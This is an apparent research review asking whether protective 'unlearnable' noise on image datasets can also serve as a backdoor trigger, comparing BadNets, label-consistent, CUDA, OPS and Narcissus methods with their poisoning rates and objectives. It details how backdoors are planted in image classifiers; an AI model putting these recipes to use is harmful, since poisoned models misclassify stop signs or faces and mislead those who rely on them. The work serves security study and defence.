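# Unlearnable Examples and Backdoor Poisoning: Can Protective Noise Act as a Trigger?

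## Unlearnable examples, backdoors and shortcuts

An image classifier learns from labelled pictures to label new ones. During training it picks up whatever predicts the label, which may not be the object in the picture. Anyone who can alter the training pictures can therefore steer what the model learns, which is called data poisoning.

People poison data for different reasons. Some want to keep their photographs out of other people's models, so they add a faint perturbation, called protective noise, before publishing them. The pictures are unlearnable examples if a model trained on them does poorly on clean data of the same kind. Others want to control a model that somebody else relies on, so they plant a backdoor. This is a learned behaviour in which a pattern, called the trigger, makes an otherwise accurate model output a class the attacker chose, called the target class.

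Unlearnable examples and backdoors both teach a model to treat a small added pattern as evidence for a label. If a model has learned to associate protective noise with a label, someone might be able to choose its output by adding that noise to a new image. A tool for protecting photographs would then also let anyone who has the noise control the output of any model trained on them. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2021 to 2024 and used small image classifiers, so their results cover a narrow range of systems.

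### Two aims, one mechanism

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in clean test data. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites the example of classifiers that fail to recognise a cow without grass behind it, because cows and grass appeared together in the training photographs. Protective noise is also a shortcut, but one that someone adds deliberately.

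According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), this kind of protection applies when a developer scrapes released images for training. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method that most later work builds on and set out what the owner of the images can do. The owner may change their own images only once, before uploading them, and has no access to the full training set and no say in the training. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 works, gives the trainer control over everything else: the architecture, the starting weights, the training procedure and any data augmentation. The owner therefore computes the noise on a surrogate model, which may differ from the trainer's model, and hopes that the effect carries over. The protection succeeds if the trained model has low clean accuracy, meaning low accuracy on unperturbed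 test images.

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) gives two conditions that a backdoor must satisfy. Clean accuracy must stay close to that of an unpoisoned model, and the attack success rate, the share of triggered test images that the model puts in the target class, must be high. Guo and colleagues exclude test images that already belong to the target class. An accurate model would put those there with or without a trigger, so counting them would inflate the rate.

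Work on unlearnable examples and work on backdoors use the same words for opposite parties. Zhang and Xia's group call the party that perturbs the data the "defender" and the party that trains the model the "adversary", whereas in work on backdoors the attacker perturbs the data.

| | Unlearnable examples | Backdoor poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Low clean accuracy | Normal clean accuracy, plus control of the output when the trigger is present |
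| Who perturbs the data | The owner, before release | An attacker who supplies data, or a dishonest trainer |
| Share perturbed | Ideally all of it, or all of one class | Usually a minority |
| Labels | Correct | False (dirty-label) or correct (clean-label) |
| At test time | Clean images arrive and the model gets them wrong | The model gets clean images right and puts triggered ones in the target class |

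Protective noise and backdoor poisoning differ in the clean accuracy of the resulting model, which depends on how much of the data carries the pattern as well as on the pattern itself. Huang and colleagues rule out backdoors as a means of protecting data because a backdoor leaves clean accuracy intact. Yu and colleagues name two further differences, that protective noise is imperceptible and that its advanced forms vary from image to image, while a trigger goes on many images unchanged. Neither difference always holds. *SoK*, a comparison of trigger designs by Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), includes a backdoor attack called SSBA that hides a separate, invisible perturbation in every image, and one form of Huang's noise is identical across a whole class.

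### Backdoors with false labels and with true ones

The standard dirty-label backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). In its threat model, a customer pays an outside firm to train a network and tests the result on a private set of clean images before accepting it. The firm is dishonest and can do anything as long as the network passes this test.

Their simplest case used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied a random subset of the training images, brightened one pixel or a small group of pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a false label and trained on the enlarged set. They repeated this for all 90 pairs of a true digit and a false one. With the single-pixel trigger, the error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17% higher than an ordinary network's, so the customer's test would not have revealed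 the backdoor. When the pixel was lit, the network failed to give the attacker's chosen label at most 0.09% of the time. The attack succeeded even when triggered images made up 10% of the training set.

The same method worked on American traffic signs. With a yellow square, a bomb or a flower as the trigger, the poisoned detectors classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

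Anyone who looks through such a training set will find stop signs with the wrong label. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that dirty-label attacks are vulnerable to defences that check whether a label fits its image. A clean-label attack avoids this by perturbing images but keeping their correct labels. Unlearnable examples are also perturbed images with correct labels, so they are more similar to clean-label attacks than to dirty-label ones.

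A label-consistent attack is also harder to carry out. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) first tried simply stamping a black-and-white corner pattern on images of the target class in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes of 5,000. With the pattern on a quarter of the class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten possible targets. Their explanation is that a model can already classify a correctly labelled image of a bird by recognising the bird, so learning the pattern helps it little.

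They then made the birds harder to recognise before adding the pattern. One method was to add error-maximising (adversarial) noise, a perturbation optimised to raise a model's loss on the correct label. The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, and it is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. They computed the noise on a separately trained model. The images still looked like birds to a person, but the corner pattern was now the easiest way for a model to predict the label. With 75 such images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the target classes, with no apparent change in clean accuracy.

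The training losses support this explanation. The poisoned images had a low loss throughout training, no higher than that of clean images. When Turner and colleagues removed the corner pattern from the same images, the loss stayed high, so the model was relying on the pattern to label them.

In this attack, the noise makes an image's content less useful for predicting its label, and the attacker later adds the corner pattern to a test image as the trigger. Turner's experiment shows that weakening the content makes a model rely more on other features that predict the label. It does not show that noise spread over a whole image can be the trigger, because the noise was not used that way. Even with this noise, keeping the labels correct makes the attack harder. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes clean-label backdoors as needing more poisoned data and succeeding less often than attacks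 that change labels.

### How error-minimising noise works

Huang and colleagues' error-minimising noise is optimised to lower a model's loss on the correct label, whereas adversarial noise is optimised to raise it. Training changes a model in proportion to its error, so an image that the model already classifies correctly with near-certainty changes it very little. If the noise alone produces that certainty, the model never has to learn the image's content.

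Write x for an image, y for its label, δ for the noise, θ for the weights of the surrogate f, and L for the loss. The noise comes from solving

minimise over θ the average, over all (x, y), of [ min over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ], with every pixel of δ between −ε and +ε.

Here ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel. For CIFAR-10 it is 8/255, or about 3% of the range from black to full brightness. *To See is Not to Learn* (2026) assigns the inner minimisation to the owner, who makes each image trivially easy to fit, and the outer one to the trainer, who fits a model to the result. It is unusual for both to minimise the same quantity; the better-known adversarial training sets a minimisation against a maximisation.

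Nobody solves this exactly. Huang and colleagues alternate between the two parts, starting from an untrained surrogate:

1. Train the surrogate on perturbed images for a few batches. For CIFAR-10 the number is 10.
2. Hold the weights still. For each image, compute how the loss would change with each pixel, and move every pixel by ε/10 in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Project the result back into the budget: wherever the total change to a pixel exceeds ε, cut it to ε.
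4. Measure the surrogate's error on the perturbed images. If it is still above a threshold, return to the first step; otherwise stop and release the images.

In symbols, the second and third steps are x′ ← Π(x′ − η · sign(∇L)), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, η = ε/10 is the step size and Π is the cut. Changing the minus to a plus gives the usual method for making adversarial noise.

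Huang and colleagues train the surrogate in short bursts, and say that the model updates have to be limited for the noise to be effective. A plausible reason is that a fully trained surrogate would already recognise the images from their content, leaving little loss for the noise to remove. They call the procedure bi-level optimisation, but Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) object in *When Priors Backfire* that it is in effect an alternating min-min, since it switches between the two problems without fully solving either.

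The noise can be sample-wise or class-wise. Sample-wise noise is a separate perturbation for each image. To make it, the second step runs 20 times per round, and the process stops once the error falls below 1%. Class-wise noise is one perturbation shared by all images of a class, and it accumulates as the procedure passes from image to image. Here the second step runs once per image, so that the noise is not fitted to any single image, and the process stops at an error of 10%. Huang and colleagues computed class-wise noise on a fifth of the training images and applied it to all of them. This took roughly a tenth of the time that ordinary training takes, compared with 60% for sample-wise noise.

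Class-wise noise already looks very much like a trigger, because the same pattern appears on thousands of images with the same label. Sample-wise noise has no recurring pattern, so it is not obvious what an attacker would paste onto a new image. Huang and colleagues also attribute the two forms' effects to different causes. In their account, a model learns class-wise noise because it correlates explicitly with the label, while sample-wise noise works by making each image too easy to be worth learning from.

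Training a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, from scratch on a fully protected CIFAR-10 reduced its clean accuracy from 94.77% to 19.93% with sample-wise noise and from 94.95% to 16.42% with class-wise noise. Random guessing gives 10%. The noise was generated using a ResNet-18 surrogate, but it also worked on other architectures. A DenseNet-121 reached only 20.25% with sample-wise noise and 14.71% with class-wise noise, and the older VGG-11 reached 29.00% and 16.93%.

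Those figures are for models trained from random weights. Developers now commonly start from a network pretrained on a large dataset such as ImageNet. Li and colleagues found that a pretrained ResNet-18 still reached 61.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise, against 84.10% on clean data under the same training. A model that can already recognise objects relies less on the shortcut. The 2021 result therefore holds for training from scratch but applies much less to present practice.

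### A toy model of the question

Suppose a classifier sees two numbers in each picture. Content is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. Noise is +1 for the cats' protective noise, −1 for the dogs', and 0 for a clean picture. The model computes

score = w1 · content + w2 · noise

and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The weights below are illustrative and come from no experiment. Each row follows the same cat through four situations.

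| Weights (w1, w2) | In training, with cat noise | Clean | With dog noise | With dog noise, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) | 5 | 0 | −5 | −10 |
| (3, 4) | 7 | 3 | −1 | −5 |
| (3, 2) | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

With a weight of 0 on content and 5 on noise, the model has learned nothing from the content, so the training images were unlearnable. It can only guess on a clean cat, and it labels the cat a dog when the dogs' noise is added. Weights (3, 4) give a backdoor: the model labels a clean cat correctly, but adding the same noise makes it answer dog. With (3, 2), the model has learned something from the noise, but the content outweighs it until the noise is twice as strong. All three models label every training image correctly, so a developer couldn't tell from training accuracy which one they have.

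Clean accuracy in this model depends only on w1, and noise of strength s flips the answer when s · w2 exceeds w1. If a model is trained only on protected images, noise acts as a trigger almost trivially, since the model's output depends only on noise. This isn't a proper backdoor, because the model is useless on clean images and nobody would deploy it. The more interesting case is a training set with enough clean data to restore w1, where the question is whether w2 stays large enough for noise to flip the answer. We can't determine this from the algebra, and a real network doesn't have two separate weights to inspect.

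The third row matters in practice because the owner must keep the perturbation small enough for published photographs to look normal, while someone attacking a deployed model may not care how the image looks. Turner and colleagues trained on a faint version of their corner pattern and tested with the full-strength one. Whenever the faint pattern worked on more than 20% of test images, the full-strength one worked on essentially all of them. This result is only suggestive for protective noise, because the experiment used a corner pattern on deliberately weakened images. But it does show that a failed test at the training strength doesn't rule out that the model has learned the association.

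### Poisoning rate and class share

Two numbers describe how much of a training set carries a perturbation, and papers on these subjects do not all report the same one. The poisoning rate is the perturbed share of the whole training set. The class share, written α, is the perturbed share of one class. (The letters are no guide from paper to paper: Guo and colleagues use α for the whole set and β for the class.)

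At a poisoning rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, 500 of the 50,000 training images are perturbed. If all of them come from one class of 5,000, α is 10% for that class. If they are spread evenly, each class has 50 perturbed images and α is 1% for every class. When classes are the same size and all the perturbed images are in one class, α is the poisoning rate times the number of classes. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images but a hundred classes, so a 1% rate would be enough to cover an entire class.

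Clean-label attacks usually poison only images from the target class, so their poisoning rates look small when measured against the whole training set. When Turner and colleagues poisoned 300 images, they altered 0.6% of the training set but 6% of the target class. Dirty-label attacks can use images from any class, so the size of one class doesn't limit their poisoning rates; the earlier studies that Abad and colleagues tabulate used rates from 0.5% to 50%.

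For unlearnable examples, the gap between the two numbers determines whether protection works. Huang and colleagues perturbed a random 80% of CIFAR-10 with sample-wise noise, which puts α near 80% in every class, and the model still reached 86.85% accuracy. Training on only the clean 20% gave 84.30%, so the protected images contributed very little, but the model still learned every class from the clean ones. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats the loss of unlearnability when clean data are mixed in as a general weakness of existing methods.

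Huang and colleagues also perturbed every image of a single class, the birds. The poisoning rate was 10%, but α was 100%. With class-wise noise, the model misclassified almost all clean birds, while accuracy on the other nine classes barely changed. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports the same pattern with newer noise, and accuracy on protected classes dropped to nearly 0%. Failing on one class in ten lowers overall accuracy by at most ten points, so the average can look much the same whether every class is lightly poisoned or one class is fully poisoned.

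The gap is widest in face recognition, because each person is a class. In another of Huang's experiments, all the training photographs of 50 people out of 10,575 (about 0.5%) were protected. The system recognised clean photographs of those 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. The model works well for nearly everyone, and its training data included only protected photographs of those 50. These conditions are much closer to those for a backdoor than a fully protected dataset is.

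Turner and colleagues reached the same result starting from a backdoor attack. Poisoning up to 25% of the target class did not affect clean accuracy. When they poisoned all 5,000 images of the class (α = 100%), the backdoor made the class unlearnable, because the model came to rely fully on the trigger to recognise it and misclassified all clean images of the class.

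## Direct tests of protective noise as a trigger

A researcher can test whether protective noise works as a trigger by training a model on protected images, adding the noise to clean test images and counting how often the model outputs the class the noise belongs to. Several groups ran versions of this test between 2018 and 2024. Some trained on protected images alone, and others used mixtures of protected and clean images.

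### Models trained only on protected images

Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, trained a ResNet-18 on each of four fully protected versions of CIFAR-10. In each version, every class has its own perturbation:

- CUDA blurs all images of a class with the same small filter.
- OPS (One-Pixel Shortcut) recolours a single pixel, in the same way for every image of a class.
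- AR (autoregressive) adds a texture generated with a sliding window, by a different process for each class.
- Regions-4 adds a faint, grid-like pattern.

The four methods differ a lot in visibility. The largest change to any pixel in an image averages 3% of the brightness range under Regions-4, 9% under AR, 54% under CUDA and 68% under OPS.

To show that models trained on such data learn the perturbation instead of the content, Kim and Sandoval-Segura perturbed the test images in three ways, giving each image its own class's perturbation, the next class's, or a randomly chosen class's. With ten classes, a model that relies on the perturbation alone should score 100%, 0% and 10%, respectively. The last column below is not theirs and is included to check the random-class result.

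| Training data | Own class's perturbation | Next class's | Random class's | Random class's, as predicted from the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 93.17% | 6.38% | 14.88% | 15.1% |
| OPS | 86.33% | 0.86% | 12.41% | 9.4% |
| AR | 100% | 0% | 10.40% | 10.0% |
| Regions-4 | 99.99% | 0.25% | 10.42% | 10.2% |

A randomly drawn perturbation belongs to the image's own class one time in ten. If the next class is typical of the nine wrong ones, accuracy with a random perturbation should be a tenth of the first column plus nine tenths of the second. For CUDA that is 0.1 × 93.17 + 0.9 × 6.38, or about 15.1, and the reported accuracy is 14.88. With 10,000 test images, chance alone shifts the score by about 0.3 points, so CUDA, AR and Regions-4 all fit this estimate.

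The reported figure for OPS is three points above the prediction, about ten times what chance would explain. The two would agree if accuracy averaged about 4.2% across the nine wrong pixels, rather than the 0.86% measured with the next class's pixel. Some classes' pixels evidently override the image less reliably than others, and the next-class test happened to use the more reliable pairings.

These figures are accuracies, not attack success rates. An accuracy of 0% with the next class's noise means that the model got every image wrong, but it doesn't show whether the model chose the noise's class or one of the eight other wrong classes. A model could also score 100%, 0% and 10% by labeling an image correctly when the noise matches and otherwise picking one of the nine wrong classes at random. An attacker who wanted a particular class would then get it only 11% of the time.

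Such a model is unlikely, because it would have to recognise the image to detect the mismatch. Models trained on fully protected data recognise very little. The CUDA model's accuracy on clean images, for example, was 23.25%. A model that can't tell a frog from a ship probably classifies both as "ship" when they carry the ships' noise. The AR model's attack success rate is therefore likely to be close to 100%, but this is an inference from the accuracies.

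The low clean accuracy also makes the wrong-class figures weaker evidence that the filter controls the output. The CUDA model already misclassified about 77% of clean images, so blurring them with the next class's filter raised its error rate by only 17 points. The rise in accuracy from 23.25% to 93.17% when images are blurred with their own class's filter is better evidence.

*CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023), which introduced the method, had already reported two of these tests on it. Each class gets a 3 × 3 grid of weights, with a 1 at a random position and random numbers between 0 and 0.3 elsewhere. Sliding this grid over an image replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbourhood, and a final step rescales the result to the normal brightness range. The method needs no surrogate model, and the grids come from a private random seed.

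Averaged over three trained models, accuracy was 21.34% on clean test images, 99.91% on images with their own class's filter, and 2.53% on images with the next class's filter. Sadasivan and colleagues call this evidence that CUDA can also be used for backdoor attacks. That is only partly right, because although the filter appears to control the output, a model with 21% clean accuracy has no backdoor by the usual definition.

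They also checked whether the blur had destroyed the content. When they blurred all ten classes with one shared filter, clean accuracy was still 90.47%. The content was therefore still available to the model, which failed to learn it because each filter was linked to a class.

The two CUDA experiments used the same architecture and blur settings but got somewhat different results with the matching filter (93.17% and 99.91%). Several things could explain the gap, since the filters are random and Kim and Sandoval-Segura trained for 60 epochs (passes through the data), while Sadasivan's group trained for 100. This gap is a reason not to read much into differences of a few points between the four perturbations.

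Pretraining could matter more. When Sadasivan and colleagues fine-tuned all of a pretrained ResNet-18 on CUDA images, clean accuracy rose to 42.42%, compared with 94.19% after fine-tuning on clean data. They did not report how the class filters affect that model's output, so their results do not show how pretraining affects the trigger.

### Mixtures of clean and protected images

Huang and colleagues ran the test that bears most directly on the question. In an appendix to their 2021 paper, they asked whether class-wise noise could serve as a trigger when only part of the training set carries it. They compared three kinds of noise, all with one pattern per class and all within a budget of 8/255:

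- random noise, drawn once for each class;
- error-maximising noise, made with a procedure that looks for a single pattern able to fool a trained model on many images;
- their own error-minimising noise.

For each kind, they trained six ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 at poisoning rates from 0% to 100%. For each clean test image, they then picked a random target class other than the true one, added that class's noise and counted a success if the model output the target. Unlike the accuracies above, this is a proper attack success rate, averaged over all ten possible targets.

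Error-maximising noise passed 75% attack success at a poisoning rate of 20%. Random and error-minimising noise needed at least 80% poisoning to do about as well. Huang and colleagues conclude that neither is an effective trigger and that their method differs from a backdoor attack.

In the experiment with error-maximising noise, about 1,000 of each class's 5,000 images carried the noise if it was spread evenly over the classes, as in the paper's other mixing experiments. The paper does not give this model's clean accuracy, but it was probably high, because the 80% of the data without noise was enough on its own to reach 93.75%. The model would then have had ten working triggers, one for each class, even though no training image was mislabelled.

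Their explanation is that error-maximising noise makes images hard to classify, which forces the model to focus more on them and memorise more of the noise. This agrees with the experiment by Turner and colleagues, in which adversarial noise obscured the content and a corner pattern served as the trigger. In Huang's version, the same noise both weakens the content and gives the model a feature it can learn instead, because every protected image of the class carries the same pattern. So a faint perturbation spread over the whole image can act as a trigger, a possibility that Turner's experiment had left open.

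Another possible explanation is that noise that causes errors across many images may change the output of a model that never saw it in training. Guo and colleagues describe an attack by Zhong and colleagues that exploits this. It uses a pattern that already pushes images towards the target class on a surrogate model, then strengthens the effect by training on falsely labelled copies. At poisoning rates of 1.7% to 4.7%, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time on German traffic signs.

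This probably does not account for much of Huang's result. An error-maximising pattern for birds makes a model stop recognising birds, so there is no obvious reason for a clean model to classify a frog image as a bird when the pattern is added. A model that does so most likely learned to associate the pattern with birds during training. The models at a 0% rate are the control, since they were trained without the noise.

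#### Good protection and good triggers

Error-maximising noise can also protect data, though less well than error-minimising noise. Huang and colleagues added class-wise noise to every training image and found that random, error-maximising and error-minimising noise all eventually stopped the model from learning much about clean images. Random noise failed if training stopped early, at around the 15th epoch. Clean accuracy peaked at 50% with error-maximising noise and stayed below 23% throughout training with error-minimising noise.

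Of the three types of noise, error-minimising noise therefore protected data best, while error-maximising noise worked best as a trigger. Random noise, which involves no optimisation, was about as good a trigger as error-minimising noise. How well a perturbation protects data evidently doesn't predict how well it works as a trigger.

A likely reason is that, on a fully protected dataset, the noise only has to be easier to learn than the images' content, and error minimisation makes it very easy to learn. When there are also plenty of clean images, the model has to learn the content anyway to classify them. It can then use that content to classify the protected images too, so it gains little from the noise unless the noise interferes with the content, as error-maximising noise does.

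#### The overlap near 80%

Huang and colleagues are right that their noise is an inefficient trigger, but it is still a trigger. It needed about four times as many perturbed images as error-maximising noise, and far more than an ordinary backdoor attacker could supply. They also measured clean accuracy at the proportions of perturbed images where the trigger starts to work, again on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18.

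| Share of training images with class-wise error-minimising noise | Clean accuracy after training on everything | Clean accuracy after training on the clean images only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95% | 94.95% |
| 20% | 94.24% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 92.99% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.10% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 87.23% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 16.42% | no clean images |

At 80%, the model classifies 87.23% of clean images correctly, and the noise becomes an effective trigger at around this percentage. This corresponds to weights of (3, 4) in the toy model, where the content determines the answer on a clean image but the noise overrides it when present. At 100%, clean accuracy falls to 16.42%, and the weights are closer to (0, 5).

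An accuracy of 87% is arguably not normal, since a model trained on fully clean data gets almost 95%. The loss of nearly eight points looks conspicuous next to the *BadNets* attack on handwritten digits, which barely reduced accuracy. However, a developer who scraped this dataset has no clean copies of the protected images to compare with. The developer could only retrain without the protected images, assuming they could be identified, and accuracy would then fall to 84.30%. By that comparison the protected images are slightly useful, so the developer has no reason to remove them.

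The overlap rests on a loose statement. Huang and colleagues say that their noise needs a rate of at least 80% to reach a "similar level" of attack success, but they report only six rates between 0% and 100%, so the point at which it becomes effective is uncertain. They also report clean accuracy and attack success in separate experiments without saying whether the same trained models produced both, so 87% clean accuracy and 75% attack success can't be treated as a measured pair. Still, the natural reading is that a single model can be both fairly accurate and fairly easy to trigger.

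CUDA may have a similar overlap. Sadasivan and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 85.61% when 80% of CIFAR-10 was blurred and the rest was clean. However, they tested the class filters on models trained on fully blurred data, so their results do not show how much the filters still control predictions after training on the mixture.

#### Stronger noise at test time

Huang measured attack success rates with the noise as generated, within the budget of 8/255. An attacker can amplify the noise, and doing so made Turner's faint corner pattern far more effective.

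According to Guo and colleagues, an attack that Barni and colleagues published in 2019 depends on this. The attack added a faint brightness ramp or a pattern of stripes to 20% or 30% of the target class's images and left the labels correct. At test time it used a stronger version of the same pattern. It worked on handwritten digits and German traffic signs with a negligible loss of accuracy on clean images.

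These patterns cover the whole image, as protective noise does, but even the training versions were about 2.5 to 4 times as strong as Huang's budget allows. Error-minimising noise at a class share of 20% or 30% may therefore leave a link that is too weak to activate at 8/255 but would activate at 16/255 or 24/255.

### One class protected completely

A single attacker could not poison 80% of a dataset, and image owners would reach that rate only if most of them adopted the same protection. But the rate for the whole dataset can be much lower if all the noise is in one class, as in Huang's "bird" experiment.

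In that experiment, the model misclassified clean birds as other classes but did not misclassify images from other classes as birds. We would expect this if the model had learned to require the noise before predicting "bird". Adding the noise to a clean frog should then produce "bird" quite often. Huang and colleagues evaluated this model only on clean images, so they did not test this prediction.

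The same pattern held when they protected several classes at once. They computed noise on ImageNet, matched the ImageNet classes to similar ones in CIFAR-10, and used the noise to protect all the CIFAR-10 airplanes, cars, ships and trucks. The model failed on these four classes and worked normally on the other six.

Three years before Huang's paper, Alberti, Pondenkandath and colleagues (2018) ran a trigger test on a single wholly perturbed class in *Are You Tampering With My Data?*. They picked one pixel position at random and set its blue value to zero in every training image of a class, such as airplanes, keeping the labels correct. They then made the same change to test images of a different class and left the test airplanes unchanged.

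Their procedure sets three conditions:

1. Accuracy on the altered class must look normal during training and validation, where its images carry the pixel.
2. Test images of the other class should often be misclassified as the altered class once they carry the pixel.
3. Test images of the altered class should often be misclassified when they do not carry the pixel.

Alberti and colleagues use the third condition to confirm that the pixel causes the effect. They acknowledge in a footnote that this condition would be undesirable in a realistic attack, because a model's failure to recognize a class attracts notice. That failure, however, is the aim of someone protecting photographs. The same one-pixel change therefore plants a trigger and makes a class unlearnable.

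They tested six networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table gives the error rate on the class that carries the pixel at test time, first for networks trained on the original data and then for networks trained on the altered data.

| Network | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, altered | SVHN, original | SVHN, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 28.7% | 87.2% | 12.9% | 91.4% |
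| AlexNet | 11.1% | 83.7% | 5.5% | 97% |
| VGG-16 | 5.3% | 90.1% | 3.7% | 98.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 23.8% | 42.4% | 3.6% | 40.9% |
| ResNet-18 adapted to small images | 4.7% | 74.1% | 3.9% | 89.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.6% | 60.7% | 2.6% | 68.1% |

Like Kim and Sandoval-Segura's wrong-class figures, these numbers count every misclassification, whichever class the network chose. Alberti and colleagues say the method makes the network recognise one class as another, but the table alone doesn't establish how often. The experiment also covers only one pair of classes in each dataset, whereas Huang's attack success rates average over all targets.

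The standard ResNet-18 was the hardest to trigger. Alberti and colleagues suspect that image size plays a role, because the standard network is designed for images 224 pixels wide and these are 32. The version they adapted to small images was much easier to trigger. DenseNet-121 was the most accurate network on clean data and one of the harder ones to trigger, though the pixel still raised its error rate on CIFAR-10 from 2.6% to 60.7%.

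OPS, the single-pixel method that Kim and Sandoval-Segura tested, uses almost the same perturbation as Alberti and colleagues did. Alberti's group picked a pixel at random and altered one class, while OPS chooses the pixel more carefully and gives one to every class. Alberti and colleagues presented their method as a backdoor, and OPS came later as a way to make data unlearnable. The pixel can have either effect, and which one people notice depends on whether their test images contain it.

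#### Would anyone deploy such a model?

Guo and colleagues call Alberti's method the first clean-label backdoor attack but criticise it on two grounds. The network learns the pixel as a necessary feature of the altered class, so it fails on clean images of that class. They also argue that an attacker who only contributes data could not realistically alter every training image of a class. They contrast it with the attack by Barni and colleagues, which altered at most 30% of the class and kept the class recognisable.

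Both objections hold for an ordinary attacker but are weaker for protective noise. In face recognition, anyone who protects all their photographs before publishing them alters a whole class without any special access. Huang and colleagues' face recognition experiment covered this case, but it did not test whether one protected person's noise, added to a stranger's photograph, would make the system identify the stranger as that person.

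Whether a developer detects the problem depends on which images they use to check the model. Alberti and colleagues altered the validation images along with the training images, and the accuracy curves looked the same as for a network trained on the original data. A developer who scrapes protected photographs and sets some aside for validation would also be checking the model on altered images. A ResNet-18 trained on the fully protected AR dataset would also do very well on this kind of check, since it scored 100% on new images that carried the matching noise. The failure appears only on clean images from another source, such as the private test set that the customer held in *BadNets*.

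Alberti and colleagues thought the attack could probably be extended so that the network still recognises the altered class without the pixel. Huang's results with mixtures of protected and clean images support this. When roughly 80% of every class was protected, the remaining 1,000 or so clean images per class were enough for the model to still recognise clean images.

### Noise that differs from image to image

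Everything so far concerns noise with a shared pattern or rule for each class. Huang's trigger test covers only class-wise noise, not sample-wise noise. The two kinds leave almost the same clean accuracy when 80% of the training images are protected, but this does not show whether the model would respond to sample-wise noise on a new image.

The CUDA and AR results show that a trigger does not have to be a fixed set of pixel changes. A CUDA filter mixes neighbouring pixels in each image, so it changes a picture of a dark ship differently from one of a white ship, and there is no single pattern to copy between images. AR noise also comes from a process specific to each class. In both cases, the trained model recognised the effect of the class's filter or process on unseen test images.

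No one specified such a rule for sample-wise error-minimising noise, and Huang and colleagues hold that this noise has no explicit correlation with the label. If they are right, noise taken from one training image should have little effect on another image. The noise could still transfer, though, if the optimisation happens to give all images of a class something in common.

Some of their other experiments fall between class-wise and sample-wise noise. They generated two sets of class-wise noise and gave each training image one of the two at random, so each pattern appeared on about half of its class. Clean accuracy was 25.41%, compared with 16.42% for a single set. They point out that adding more sets would eventually produce sample-wise noise. They also confined the class-wise noise to a 16 × 16 patch, a quarter of the image, placed at a random position each time, and clean accuracy was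 19.19%. With an 8 × 8 patch, the protection mostly failed and accuracy was 87.23%.

Models can therefore rely on noise that has several versions or moves around within the image. A small movable patch is much closer to a conventional backdoor trigger than noise covering the whole image. Huang and colleagues measured only clean accuracy for these intermediate cases. Trigger tests would show how quickly control over the output fades as the noise becomes less uniform.

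True sample-wise noise takes more care to test because there are two ways to do it. In one, an attacker copies the noise from a protected image of the target class and adds it to a new picture. If the model then assigned that picture to the target class, this would be good evidence that it had learned something general about the class's noise.

The attacker could instead compute fresh noise for the new picture by lowering a surrogate's loss on the target label. For a picture of a frog and the target "ship", this means searching for a small change that makes the surrogate classify the picture as "ship". This is also how one makes an ordinary targeted adversarial example, which can fool a model trained on clean data, so a high success rate would not by itself reveal a backdoor. The experimenter would have to test the same noisy pictures on a model trained on clean data. Only the difference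 between the two success rates could count as an effect of the protected images.

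## How the two kinds of perturbation are constructed

Most protective noise and many backdoor triggers come from the same kind of calculation, which adds a perturbation to training images, measures a surrogate model's loss on a label, and adjusts the perturbation to lower or raise that loss. The methods differ mainly in the surrogate, which may be fully trained or still learning, and in the images they use. These choices help explain why some patterns work as triggers after a few dozen images and others need thousands.

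### Class-wise noise and the Narcissus trigger

Class-wise error-minimising noise, from Huang, Ma and colleagues' 2021 paper, has one pattern δ_c for each class c. With f, θ and L as before, the noise comes from the problem

minimise over θ and every δ_c: the sum, over all classes c and all images x of class c, of L(f_θ(x + δ_c), c).

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *NARCISSUS*, built a clean-label backdoor attack on a single pattern δ for one target class t:

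minimise over δ: the sum, over images x of class t, of L(f_θ*(x + δ), t).

Both problems limit how far any pixel may change. The star marks weights that the attacker has trained and then frozen. Keeping only class t in the protective problem and freezing the weights turns it into the Narcissus problem. If t is "bird", each bird image contributes the same term to both sums.

Freezing the surrogate's weights changes the kind of pattern produced. Huang and Ma's surrogate starts from scratch and trains only on perturbed images, so it can learn to associate almost any pattern with "bird". The Narcissus surrogate already recognises objects, so the loss falls only if the pattern contains something that the surrogate already associates with birds. Zeng and colleagues describe the result as the most robust, representative feature of the target class.

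Zeng and colleagues chose this design because earlier clean-label attacks used arbitrary triggers. According to them, an arbitrary trigger has no connection to the target class, so a model needs many examples to learn the link. In 2021, Guo and colleagues described three routes to a clean-label backdoor. An attacker could use a strong pattern, such as Barni's stripes, or weaken the images' content, as Turner did. The third route, feature collision, alters target-class images until a network represents them much like triggered images of another class.

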